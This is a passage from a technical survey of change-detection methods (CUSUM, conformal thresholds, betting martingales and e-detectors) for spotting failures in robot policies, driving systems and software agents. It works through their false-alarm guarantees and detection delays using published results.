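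In *DeepLLR-CUSUM*, Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues (2025) train the classifier beforehand, which removes the wait. Their nominal data are measurements of network traffic, and they create the post-change data by altering the shape of the distribution and the dependence between observations. They estimate w from the classifier's outputs on nominal data, multiply its outputs by w, and choose the threshold by resampling blocks of nominal data. They report average delays of 1.2 to 1.3 samples, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumes normal distributions and 28 to 55 for one based on a network's forecasting errors. The changes were so large that most alarms came at the first sample, so the test shows little about how the method handles faint changes, where accumulating evidence matters most.

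### Score matching

Some models of complex data give a density only up to an unknown constant. They can show that one image is twice as likely as another, but computing the density itself would require integrating over all possible images. If f₀ and f₁ come from two such models, their log-likelihood ratio contains an unknown constant, which has the same effect as a wrong reference value.

Score matching avoids the constant by using only the slope of the log-density, which stays the same if the density is multiplied by any number. Statisticians call this slope the score, but it is not an anomaly score. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) builds on the Hyvärinen score, which for a single variable is

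S(x; f) = ½ (slope of log f at x)² + (second derivative of log f at x)

The CUSUM increment is S(x; f₀) − S(x; f₁). In the running example, S(x; f₀) is x²/2 − 1 and S(x; f₁) is (x − 1)²/2 − 1, so the increment is x − ½, which equals the log-likelihood ratio. The two usually differ in other cases, but CUSUM still works because the increment is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The average after the change is half the Fisher divergence, which is the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log densities.

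Adibi and colleagues give an example in which score matching loses nearly all the information. One feature has variance 0.1 and its mean rises by 0.1, while another has variance 10 and its mean rises by 10. The second feature supplies 99% of the divergence. The log-likelihood ratio gives both features the same weight, but score matching divides by the variance twice instead of once, so it gives the first feature 100 times the weight of the second. This cuts the information rate from 5.05 nats to 0.198, which is 3.92% of the original.

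Their remedy is to blur both distributions with increasing amounts of random noise and combine the increments from all the noise levels. In theory, this recovers the full divergence between the two distributions. In the simulated example, it reduced the delay by about 91% compared with plain score matching and almost matched exact CUSUM. On images, the reduction was 40 to 43% when a stream of handwritten 3s changed to 5s, and 6 to 13% when pictures of cats changed to dogs. CUSUM with a conventional density estimate, which places a small normal distribution around each stored image's features, performed about as well in both image tests.

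*Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) extends score matching to sequences in which each observation depends on the previous one, and uses it to detect changes of activity in recordings of human movement. The method could suit robots with diffusion policies, the type that Sentinel monitors. A diffusion policy generates actions by removing noise in steps, and it learns to do this by estimating the slope of the log-density of its actions. But this estimate covers only nominal behavior, and computing the increment also requires a model of behavior after the change.

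### When the real change is absent from the training data

Suppose a classifier has learned the ratio in the running example perfectly, so that Y = x − ½. If the mean falls to −3 instead of rising to 1, each score carries, on average, 4.5 nats of evidence of a change. But Y now averages −3.5, so CUSUM stays close to zero and raises fewer alarms than in normal conditions.

By the earlier proof, the information rate is D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖g), where f₀ is the nominal distribution, f₁ is the real post-change distribution, and g is the post-change distribution for which the score would be ideal. The rate is positive only if f₁ is closer to g than to f₀, as measured by these divergences. Otherwise the delay formula does not apply, and alarms occur only by chance.

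The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because w and the ARL depend only on nominal data. A monitor can therefore pass every test on normal rollouts and still be unable to detect the change that matters. A classifier's output can also be unpredictable when an observation resembles neither of its training sets, because the loss does not constrain the output there.

Sentinel's plan comparison requires no failure data, but it also misses some kinds of failure. A robot that stalls because its policy keeps producing the same output has consistent plans, so the comparison does not flag it. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the comparison caught only 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore run it alongside a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 93% of failures, but the false-alarm rate rose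 by 7 percentage points.

More varied training data helps only with the changes it covers. VLA-Scope, designed for altered scenes, still missed a failure in a scene with a new background. The robot's movements were small and showed no obvious fault, and the estimated risk was 42% at step 60.

### Measuring the loss on a language model

Itkin's study measures how much information a trained classifier loses on real data. The task is to detect when a language model begins to hallucinate, or write something its source material does not support. People had marked the hallucinated passages in the test set of 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained at least one. For each token (a word or part of a word), the monitor receives 33 features, such as the probability the language model assigned to that token. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, turns these features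 into a log-odds score, and CUSUM adds the scores.

From the features, Itkin estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats per token. The learned score has w = 0.95 and averages 0.82 after the change, so its information rate is 0.78 nats, lower by a factor of 4.5. At an ARL of 100 tokens, this gives the following delays:

| | Delay in tokens |
|---|---|
| Theoretical floor, log(100)/3.5 | 1.3 |
| Predicted for the learned score, log(100)/0.78 | 5.9 |
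| Measured, when CUSUM caught the hallucination | 11.5 |

CUSUM caught only 24% of the hallucinations. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, but their average delay was 56 to 66 tokens if each miss counts as a delay until the end of the text.

Recalibrating the network's probabilities barely helped. Rescaling the log-odds can't change I, and a more flexible adjustment raised it only from 0.78 to 0.87 nats. Itkin also added features that carried an estimated 0.83 nats of new information, but the retrained network did not detect hallucinations any faster. Changing the classifier reduced the detection delay more than adding CUSUM did. With simple thresholds on single tokens, replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9. Feeding the nonlinear classifier's scores into CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 tokens.

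The factor of 4.5 depends on the estimate of 3.5 nats, which assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed. That assumption fits the data poorly, since a CUSUM using it took about 41 tokens to detect a change. Without the assumption, the estimate is 2.8 nats, which would reduce the factor to 3.6. Itkin attributes the remaining gap between 5.9 and 11.5 tokens to strong correlation between successive scores and to delays too short for the long-run formulas to be accurate. The formulas also assume that a change is permanent, but these hallucinated passages last only 11 tokens on average. Many end before CUSUM can accumulate enough evidence, which probably explains some of the misses.

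The factor describes one set of features and one kind of change, so it is weak evidence about any particular robot. If the same factor applied in the running example, the 2.1-second delay from log(ARL)/D would increase to 9.4 seconds.

### How much normal data a threshold needs

For a learned score, the engineer has to check the false-alarm rate on recordings of normal operation. If false alarms come at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−rT), which is about 5% when rT is 3. An engineer who sees no alarm in T hours can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/T per hour.

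It takes three hours without an alarm to show that false alarms come less than once an hour, and three days to show less than once a day. For Kang and Seo's target of ten an hour in off-road driving, 18 minutes would be enough. One alarm in a recording of length T raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate from 3/T to 4.7/T, and two raise it to 6.3/T.

CUSUM's run lengths are nearly geometric, which justifies assuming a constant false-alarm rate. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their neural CUSUM on 500 simulated nominal streams. But three hours without an alarm in one room are weak evidence about the false-alarm rate in another room where normal scores are higher.

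For separate tasks, the amount of test data is measured in rollouts instead of hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the per-episode false-alarm probability is below 5% takes 59 normal rollouts without an alarm. Sentinel's plan comparison gave one false alarm in ten successful rollouts on the physical robot. With so few rollouts, the true probability could be as high as 39%.

The engineer can also use the recording to set the threshold just above the highest value that CUSUM reached in T hours. The 3/T bound still holds, because the chosen threshold has a false-alarm rate above r only if CUSUM never reached the level whose rate is r, which has probability exp(−rT). But if the engineer tries several scores on the same recording and keeps the one that looks best, the bound no longer holds and a new recording is needed.

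Because the ARL grows like e^(wh), the threshold for a low false alarm rate can be extrapolated from a short recording, but the result is sensitive to errors in w. In the running example, where w is known to be 1, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 94 seconds, or about 38 in an hour of data. Reaching one a day requires an ARL about 920 times as long, so the threshold has to rise by log(920), or 6.8, to 11.8, which agrees with Siegmund's approximation. If w were instead estimated from 1,000 independent nominal scores, its standard error would be about 0.08. At a target of one false alarm an hour, an error of that size changes the ARL by a factor of about 2.4.

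Extrapolation also assumes that the recording contains the events that cause the highest scores. If glare from the sun hits the camera once a day, an hour of data probably won't include it, and resampling that hour can't add it.

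## False-alarm guarantees without known distributions

A recording of normal operation can replace a formula for the nominal distribution. For robots that work in episodes, conformal prediction uses a few dozen successful rollouts to provide a provable bound on false alarms. Methods based on betting extend the idea to runs of any length. Neither guarantee bounds the detection delay, which depends on the score and on how the monitor accumulates it.

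### Thresholds from ranks

Suppose nine successful rollouts reach these peak scores, from lowest to highest:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8, 4.6

If a tenth successful rollout is exchangeable with the first nine, meaning that the joint distribution of all ten does not depend on their order, its peak is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. With a threshold of 4.6, a false alarm occurs only if the new peak is the highest, which has probability 10%. Lowering the threshold to 3.8 also allows a false alarm when the new peak ranks second, which raises the probability to 20%.

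For n calibration rollouts and a permitted false-alarm probability α, the threshold is the peak at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, when the peaks are ranked from lowest to highest. If that position is greater than n, no finite threshold guarantees the permitted probability. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 calibration rollouts.

The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The scores within a rollout can depend on one another in any way, as they do when camera frames are nearly identical, because each rollout contributes only one number, its peak. The peak can come from any statistic, including CUSUM's W, so an engineer can give CUSUM a per-episode false-alarm guarantee without knowing the likelihood ratio.

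The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as over new rollouts. If the 19 calibration rollouts happen to be unusually calm, the threshold will be too low for every later rollout. With the highest of 19 peaks as the threshold, the false-alarm probability is 5% on average, but about 14% of calibration sets give a probability above 10%. Using the highest of 59 peaks gives 95% confidence that the probability is below 5%. Verifying that figure in a test also takes 59 alarm-free rollouts.

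### A threshold that varies over the rollout

Scores from a learned policy usually change in the course of a normal task. Römer and colleagues observe that theirs are often lowest at the start. A constant threshold must clear the highest normal peaks, so it is too lenient wherever normal scores are low. Most recent failure detectors instead use functional conformal prediction, which produces a threshold for each time step:

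1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. From the first group, compute the mean μₜ and the typical spread sₜ of the score at each step t.
2. For each rollout in the second group, compute the standardized deviation, (score − μₜ)/sₜ, at every step. Keep only the largest value.
3. Find the threshold q for these maxima by the rank formula, with n equal to the size of the second group.
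4. In a new rollout, raise the alarm at the first step where the score exceeds μₜ + q sₜ.

For example, suppose the score averages 1 with a spread of 0.2 while the arm approaches a cup, and 4 with a spread of 1 during the grasp. If q is 2.5, the threshold is 1.5 during the approach and 6.5 during the grasp. A score of 3 during the approach sets off the alarm, whereas a constant threshold of 6.5 would miss it.

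A normal rollout triggers a false alarm exactly when its largest standardized deviation over all steps exceeds q. If whole rollouts are exchangeable, this maximum is exchangeable with the maxima from the second group, so it exceeds q with probability at most α. The split into two groups matters because the rollouts used to compute μₜ and sₜ tend to lie closer to the middle of the band than a new rollout does.

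Taking the maximum over time also matters because the chance of a false alarm accumulates across steps. With a separate 95% threshold at each step, a normal rollout of 200 independent scores would almost certainly contain a false alarm.

The guarantee does not limit detection delay. A monitor that drew one random number per rollout and ignored the robot would satisfy it. In the running example, the nominal distribution is the same at every step, so the band is flat. For 200-step episodes with a 5% false-alarm probability, the band lies at about 3.47, and individual scores take an average of 150 steps after the change to exceed it. CUSUM, which can have the same conformal guarantee, takes about 13 steps at the same false-alarm probability.

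### Three detectors from 2025

FAIL-Detect, SAFE and FIPER all use a time-varying band but compute different scores. FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure. According to Römer and colleagues, it uses a generative network to learn the distribution of the policy's internal representations of its observations, then flags observations that are unlikely under this distribution.

According to *SAFE* (2025), the likelihood-based score and random network distillation did best in FAIL-Detect's experiments, which covered only single-task policies. Random network distillation trains one network on normal data to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network tends to predict badly on observations unlike its training data, so its error measures novelty.

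*SAFE* argues that novelty is the wrong signal for vision-language-action models because people often ask them to do new tasks. Its detector learns from successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, using the activity of the policy's final layer as input. In a plot of this activity for π0-FAST, a variant of π0, failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region. This suggested that a detector trained on some tasks could recognize failures in others.

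The detector has two versions. In the first, a small network gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor adds these numbers without resetting the total. In the second, a recurrent network produces one score between 0 and 1 from everything seen so far. Training requires only a success or failure label for each rollout, not the moment when the rollout went wrong.

*SAFE* compares the detectors on simulated tasks, some of which were held out of training. The figures below give the probability that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one, so guessing would give 50%. They are averages over four combinations of policy and benchmark, except in the row for disagreement between plans, which covers three.

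| Score | Tasks used in training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance to the nearest stored features | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Disagreement between successive single plans | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| FAIL-Detect's likelihood score | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% |

Training on failures improves on a simple feature distance by only about one percentage point on familiar tasks and by about four points on held-out tasks, though the gain is not uniform. For π0 on held-out tasks, the variation in gripper commands across ten sampled actions scored 75.2%, while the two versions of SAFE scored at most 73.3%.

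These figures measure how well the scores rank rollouts and do not test the false-alarm guarantee. SAFE's band is calibrated on successful rollouts of familiar tasks. Rollouts of a new task are not exchangeable with these, so the guarantee does not cover new tasks, which the detector was designed to handle. The developers also used the same rollouts to tune the detector and calibrate the band, which weakens the guarantee even on familiar tasks, though probably less than a change of task does.

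FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, needs only successful rollouts. It measures novelty by random network distillation and uncertainty by the entropy of the policy's planned actions. It estimates the entropy by sampling a batch of plans, dividing the range of each action coordinate into bins and measuring how widely the samples scatter across the bins. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy to variance because when a policy has learned two good ways around an obstacle, its plans form two tight clusters, which have a large variance but a low entropy.

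FIPER sums each of its two scores over a short sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums are above their respective bands. Römer and colleagues report that, across five simulated and physical environments, FIPER had higher accuracy and earlier detection than the existing methods they tested.

The combined alarm can occur only if both scores have left their bands, so its false-alarm probability is at most α. The true probability is probably lower, but multiplying the two scores' probabilities would not give it, because the scores are not independent. To use the full false-alarm allowance of α, an engineer could calibrate the combination directly by taking the smaller of the two standardized deviations at each step, then applying the rank formula to the largest of these values from each rollout. This gives a lower threshold for the same α, and therefore earlier alarms.

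### Promised and realized false alarms

*MOON* (2026) directly checks a conformal threshold on simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. A trained network estimates the log-odds that the robot is more than two meters off its route, and the monitor averages the last three estimates. The threshold comes from the peaks of this average in episodes the robot completed. When the average exceeds the threshold, the system erases the policy's visual memory and hands control to a recovery policy.

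| | R2R-CE benchmark | RxR-CE benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration episodes | 635 | 1,103 |
| Permitted false-alarm probability | 10% | 7.5% |
| Realized false-alarm rate | 13.0% (152 of 1,173) | 8.0% (190 of 2,383) |
| Failed episodes with an alarm | 56.3% | 45.8% |
| Median steps from leaving the route to the alarm | 13 | 21 |

Even with a valid guarantee, the realized rate would vary because both samples are finite. If all episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference between the guaranteed and realized rates would be about 1.5 percentage points on R2R-CE and 1 point on RxR-CE. The 8.0% is therefore unremarkable, but the 13.0% is about two standard errors too high. *MOON* attributes this to calibrating in the buildings used for training and testing in new ones. That is plausible, but the R2R-CE test covers only eleven buildings. Episodes in the same building share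 its difficulties, so the real uncertainty is larger than 1.5 points.

False alarms interrupted 152 R2R-CE episodes that would otherwise have succeeded, and 68 of them then failed. The alarms still helped overall, because the system rescued 164 episodes that would have failed without them.

With these delays, a robot may travel several meters off its route before a typical alarm, since each step is a move of 25 centimeters or a turn of 15 degrees. The calibration does not limit this distance. *MOON* also applies the R2R-CE threshold, unchanged, to a task in which the robot searches for an object. The guarantee does not apply there because the episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration set, but the success rate still rose from 40.7% to 57.2%.

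### Betting on small p-values

A conformal threshold for whole rollouts needs rollouts that end. On a continuous run, a monitor can instead compare each new score with n stored normal scores and compute a p-value:

p = (1 + the number of stored scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 stored scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 0.05. Under normal conditions, p is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. After a change that raises the scores, most p-values are small.

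A conformal test martingale turns these p-values into cumulative evidence through an imaginary bet. A bettor starts with one dollar. Before each p-value arrives, the bettor chooses a payoff that averages 1 if p is uniform, and stakes everything. The power martingale uses the payoff

b(p) = εp^(ε−1)

where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = ½, the payoff is 1/(2√p), so the bettor gains when p is below 0.25 and loses otherwise. Here is a stream whose distribution changes at step 4:

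| Step | p-value | Payoff | Wealth in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 3.62 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 6.03 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 30.14 |

The monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the permitted probability of ever giving a false alarm. For a = 5%, the threshold is 20 dollars, which the bettor reaches at step 7.

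Ville's inequality justifies this threshold. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) defines a test martingale as the wealth in such a game and shows that, under the null hypothesis, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 1/a dollars, and let P be the probability that this ever happens. The expected wealth is then at least P/a. Since it cannot exceed 1, P is at most a.

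Ranking the scores loses little information in the running example. With a large set of stored scores, the bet with ε = ½ gains 0.42 nats per score after the change, compared with 0.5 for the exact likelihood ratio. Every usable score is the exact likelihood ratio for some change, and the bet's payoff is the one for a change from uniform p-values to p-values with density b(p).

With a single value of ε, the wealth keeps falling in normal conditions, as CUSUM would without its reset. The same bettor loses 0.19 nats per normal score on average. After a minute at ten scores a second, the wealth has typically fallen by 116 nats, and if a change then occurred, the wealth would take about 28 seconds to reach 20 dollars. Averaging the wealth over all values of ε reduces these losses, because a bettor with ε close to 1 risks almost nothing.

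Ville's inequality also requires each payoff to average at most 1 given the earlier p-values. If the scores are exchangeable, the monitor can meet this requirement by ranking each new score among all earlier ones, including those observed since monitoring began. Ranking against a fixed set of stored scores does not quite meet it, because if those scores happen to be low, every later p-value is slightly too small and the bettor keeps profiting from the same sampling error. Successive camera frames are a bigger problem because they are not exchangeable, so the wealth can grow even when nothing has changed.

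Ramdas and colleagues point out that, in tests of exchangeability, a bettor who sees all the data cannot find a profitable bet that is also fair under every exchangeable distribution. Conformal martingales avoid this problem by showing the bettor only the ranks of the scores.

### How an early driving monitor accumulated evidence

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies conformal martingales to camera images in a driving simulator. Earlier conformal detectors measured how strange an input was by nearest neighbors or density estimates, which are too slow for images, so Cai and Koutsoukos used neural networks instead. In their main test, a car has to brake for a stopped vehicle, and a network uses camera images to estimate the distance to it. This distance estimator was trained only in light rain, and in 92 of 200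 test episodes the rain became heavier than in training.

The alarms did not use Ville's inequality. In the first version, a generative network produced several reconstructions of each image, typically ten, and the monitor calculated a p-value from each one's error. The martingale multiplied the payoffs for one image and then started again at the next. CUSUM accumulated the evidence across images by adding the logarithm of each image's martingale, minus a constant, and resetting to zero whenever the total fell below zero. The constant and the alarm threshold both came from a search for settings with an average delay below 25 frames.

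Restarting the martingale at each image keeps it from shrinking over a long normal stretch, but ten reconstructions of one image are not independent evidence. Suppose an image is as strange as the strangest 1% of normal images, so all ten reconstructions have a p-value of 0.01. With ε = ½, their factors multiply to almost 10 million, yet one normal image in a hundred would produce a value that large. In one ordinary episode, the statistic rose because the network reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly.

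The second version computed one p-value per image and multiplied the payoffs over a sliding window of 5, 10 or 20 images. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive images are dependent but argue that they are approximately exchangeable over a short window.

Their results cast some doubt on this. With a window of 20 images and a threshold of 16 nats, one of the 108 normal episodes produced a false alarm. At about 140 images per episode, the chance of any false alarm in the whole test would have been less than 0.2% if the p-values had been calibrated and independent.

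The detector worked well in practice, giving between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes, depending on the settings, and missing none of the 92 changes. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, about a second at most. But even zero false alarms in 108 episodes is compatible with a true false-alarm probability of up to 2.7%, and Cai and Koutsoukos do not mention using separate episodes to choose the settings.

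A second test used lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor responded to novelty whether or not the car was in danger, so it detected the lines in all 105 episodes, although the car crashed in only 69.

### A new bet at every step

E-detectors avoid the debt of a single bet by starting another one at every step. If bₙ is the payoff at step n, the total wealth of all the bettors is

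Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) bₙ

and the wealth of the richest is

Cₙ = max(1, Cₙ₋₁) bₙ

These are the Shiryaev–Roberts rule and CUSUM with the payoff in place of the likelihood ratio, except that C is on the original scale rather than the log scale. On the seven p-values in the table, the total reaches 295 dollars and the richest bettor has 104, compared with 30 for the bettor who started at step 1. Part of the difference comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. A threshold of 20 limits the chance that the first bettor ever gives a false alarm to 5%, but for the total it guarantees only an average run length (ARL) of at least 20 steps.

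Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a nonnegative process whose expected value at any stopping time, when no change has occurred, is at most the expected time elapsed. Both R and C are e-detectors if every payoff has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. Either rule with a threshold of A then has an ARL of at least A, by the same argument as for the original Shiryaev–Roberts rule. The observations need not be independent or identically distributed.

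The payoffs can also be computed directly from a failure score, without p-values. Suppose the score x lies between 0 and 1, and the engineer assumes only that it averages at most 0.2 in normal conditions, whatever happened earlier. The payoff 1 + 2(x − 0.2) is then never negative and averages at most 1 in normal conditions, so it is a valid bet. A score of 0.7 doubles the wealth, and a score of 0 reduces it by 40%.

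Shin and colleagues apply a more refined bet of this kind to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assume that no game is decided by more than 80 points and that the team loses by at least one point on average before the change. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the rule detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The average and variance of the point differences changed from season to season, so a model of their full distribution would have been hard to justify.

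If an e-detector raises an alarm on reaching a threshold A, the probability of a false alarm by any stopping time σ is at most E[σ]/A. Ramdas adds the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this bound comes from some e-detector. To construct one, let M be zero until the rule raises its alarm and A from then on. The expected value of M at σ is A times the probability of an alarm by σ. By the bound, this is at most E[σ], so M is an e-detector, and it reaches A exactly when the rule raises its alarm.

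This e-detector only restates the rule, so the theorem doesn't show how to build a good monitor. But it does imply that an engineer who wants protection from early false alarms as well as a long ARL can consider only e-detectors without excluding anything useful. Ramdas shows that rules that guarantee only a long ARL correspond to "weak" e-detectors, which have to satisfy the inequality only when they cross a threshold.

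The average of two ordinary e-detectors is also an e-detector, even if they depend on each other, but the same is not always true of weak ones. A robot could therefore average an ordinary e-detector for its images with another for its actions and keep the false-alarm guarantee. If a change affects only one of the two, that e-detector must reach twice the threshold, which requires another 0.69 nats of evidence and adds about 1.4 scores to the delay in the running example.

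### What the guarantees require

The methods make different assumptions about normal operation and bound different things:

| Method | Assumption about normal operation | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold or band | New rollouts are exchangeable with calibration rollouts | False-alarm probability per episode |
| Conformal test martingale | Individual scores are exchangeable | Probability of ever giving a false alarm |
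| E-detector | Each payoff averages at most 1 given the past | ARL, and the probability of a false alarm by any given step |

For short tasks that start from similar conditions, the assumption about whole rollouts is the easiest to defend, because it permits any dependence within a rollout. It does not help with a robot that drives for days and has no comparable runs. Bounds on delay also require assumptions about the data after the change. Shin and colleagues prove such bounds for some e-detectors, usually by assuming that these data are independent of the earlier data.

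*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares CUSUM with a betting martingale on the same data. The data come from a software agent that operates a desktop computer. Its tasks, like a robot's, end in success or failure, and it completed 290 of 361. At each step, the monitor combines six signals, such as the novelty of the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's written reasoning, and CUSUM accumulates the result.

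Kumar and colleagues set CUSUM's threshold with Learn-then-Test, which starts from a high threshold and lowers it for as long as a statistical test on successful tasks shows that the false-alarm probability is at most α. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the choice of calibration tasks. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average, but it requires a somewhat higher threshold.

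With a false-alarm limit of 10%, CUSUM gave alarms in 6.6% of successful tasks and 42.3% of failed ones, with a median of 31 steps remaining. The betting martingale gave false alarms in 9.7% of successful tasks. Kumar and colleagues report that its alarms came earlier but caught fewer failures, without saying how many. One likely reason it detected less despite more false alarms is that a martingale without a reset loses value while a task is going well and must regain it before giving an alarm. The comparison covers only 71 failures of one agent, so it is limited evidence about robots.

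The CUSUM figures come from the same successful tasks that set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues repeatedly divided the successes into separate groups for fitting, calibration and testing, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and CUSUM caught 41% of failures. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% under the same false-alarm limit. But the guarantee did not hold when a stronger model took over the planning, and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled.

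## When normal behaviour changes over time

Most of the run lengths calculated so far assume that normal scores are independent draws from a single distribution. A working robot's scores depart from this in four ways:

- Task phases: scores rise and fall as the robot reaches, grasps and lifts, even when everything goes well.
- Serial dependence: successive frames are nearly identical, so another high score usually follows a high one.
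- Sites and sessions: a dim room or a slightly rotated camera can raise every score in a session by a similar amount.
- Slow drift: gripper pads wear, lenses collect dust, and a policy that keeps learning changes its own behavior.

A long recording from one room on one afternoon shows the first two but not the others. Conformal thresholds for whole rollouts have the same limitation, because rollouts from a new room or with a worn gripper are not exchangeable with those in the calibration set.

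### How much a small offset matters

In the running example, with k = 0.5 and h = 8, Siegmund's approximation gives a false alarm every 19,100 scores. Suppose that in one room the normal scores average 0.25 instead of 0. Each one now lowers the sum by only 0.25 on average, half as much as before. With Δ = −0.25 and b = 9.166, the approximation becomes

ARL ≈ 8 × (e^4.583 − 4.583 − 1) ≈ 738

A quarter of a standard deviation, too little to notice on a plot, makes false alarms 26 times as frequent. The table gives the result for other offsets, at ten scores a second:

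| Average normal score | ARL in scores | Average time to a false alarm | Average scores to detect a further rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 832,000 | 23 hours | 28.7 |
| 0 | 19,100 | 32 minutes | 16.3 |
| 0.1 | 4,750 | 8 minutes | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 738 | 74 seconds | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 8 seconds | 8.7 |

A downward offset is easier to overlook because the monitor raises fewer alarms. In a room where normal scores average −0.25, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor takes nearly twice as long to detect a rise of 1.

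Task phases also cause false alarms by raising scores for short periods. If scores average 1 during a normal two-second grasp, the sum reaches the threshold after about 16 scores. The grasp lasts for 20, so most normal grasps would set off the alarm.

### What dependence between frames does

Suppose each score has variance 1 and a correlation of r with the one before it, r² with the one before that, and so on. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The variance of a sum of n independent scores is n. With correlation, every pair of scores adds its covariance too, and for large n the variance is about

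n × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = n × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The factor V = (1 + r)/(1 − r) is the long-run variance. It is 1 for independent scores, 3 for r = 0.5 and 19 for r = 0.9.

The false alarm rate depends on the exponent w, which determines how fast the ARL grows with the threshold. In nominal conditions, n steps change the running total by −kn on average, with variance Vn. If this change is normally distributed, the average of exp(w × change) is exp(−wkn + w²Vn/2), which equals 1 when w = 2k/V. In the running example, w is therefore 1/V, and the ARL grows like e^(h/V) instead of e^h.

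At r = 0.5 and h = 8, the ARL falls from 19,100 scores to between 100 and 300, or 10 to 30 seconds. The range is wide because Siegmund's correction for overshooting the threshold assumes independent scores, and correlated scores carry the sum further past the threshold. Raising the threshold to a little over 20 restores the original ARL, but detection then takes about 42 scores on average instead of 16. Restoring the original ARL at r = 0.9 increases the average detection time to about 200 scores, or 20 seconds.

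Reading the scores more often doesn't help much. At r = 0.5, a monitor that discards every second score keeps 90% of the information about a shift in the mean, because neighbouring scores among those that remain have a correlation of only 0.25.

To set the threshold this way, the engineer has to estimate V. In *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009) estimate it from training data as the sum of the covariances at all lags. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) tests a similar correction on a detector based on moving sums. AR(1) noise could make the unadjusted detector alarm every time, but with an estimated long-run variance it worked reasonably well as long as the correlation was modest and the shift was not too small.

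Strong correlation also makes the ARL a poor summary of run lengths. In *Control Chart Monitoring of Non-Normally Distributed Time Series Data*, Deketelaere (2020) raised r toward 1 without rescaling the scores. Most runs ended quickly, but the average rose again because a few runs wandered far below zero and lasted a very long time. In the extreme case, an offset lasts a whole session and its correlation never decays, so the sum above has no finite limit and no choice of V corrects for it.

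### A monitor that alarmed on every clean stream

Betting methods do not assume a particular distribution, but they do assume exchangeable scores or fair bets. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) measured what happens when real data break that assumption. Three large pretrained models forecast data streams including electricity, weather and traffic, and a small linear model corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. The monitor ranked the error of each corrected forecast against the previous 250 errors to obtain a p-value, and bet on small p-values. It raised an alarm when its initial one-dollar stake had grown to 20 dollars, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability, and then started again from one dollar.

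Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on five streams without corrupting the data. With three forecasting models and three random seeds, this made 135 runs of 12,922 to 52,117 steps each. At the nominal 5% rate, about 7 runs should have produced an alarm, but all 135 did, with 18 to 1,340 alarms per run.

On artificial streams of independent scores, the same code gave an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so a software fault did not cause the alarms. Some of the 135 runs on real electricity and weather data may have contained genuine shifts, but a further control shows that the monitor gives alarms even without them. Han and Qu passed data with a fixed smooth pattern plus independent noise through the complete system. All 60 runs gave alarms, the first within 67 steps. The dependence must have arisen inside the system, although the control does not identify which part caused it.

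One likely source is the overlap between successive forecasts. The system forecast 96 steps ahead and moved forward one step at a time, so each forecast shared 95 of its 96 target values with the next. Another likely source is feedback, since the correction model learned from the same errors that the monitor scored, and each alarm changed how fast that model learned.

E-detectors failed in the same way. Han and Qu ran CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors on the recorded p-values, and both gave alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version gave a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas valid p-values would have produced between one and five. The e-detector theorem still holds, but it requires each bet to average at most 1 given the past, and these bets did not meet that condition.

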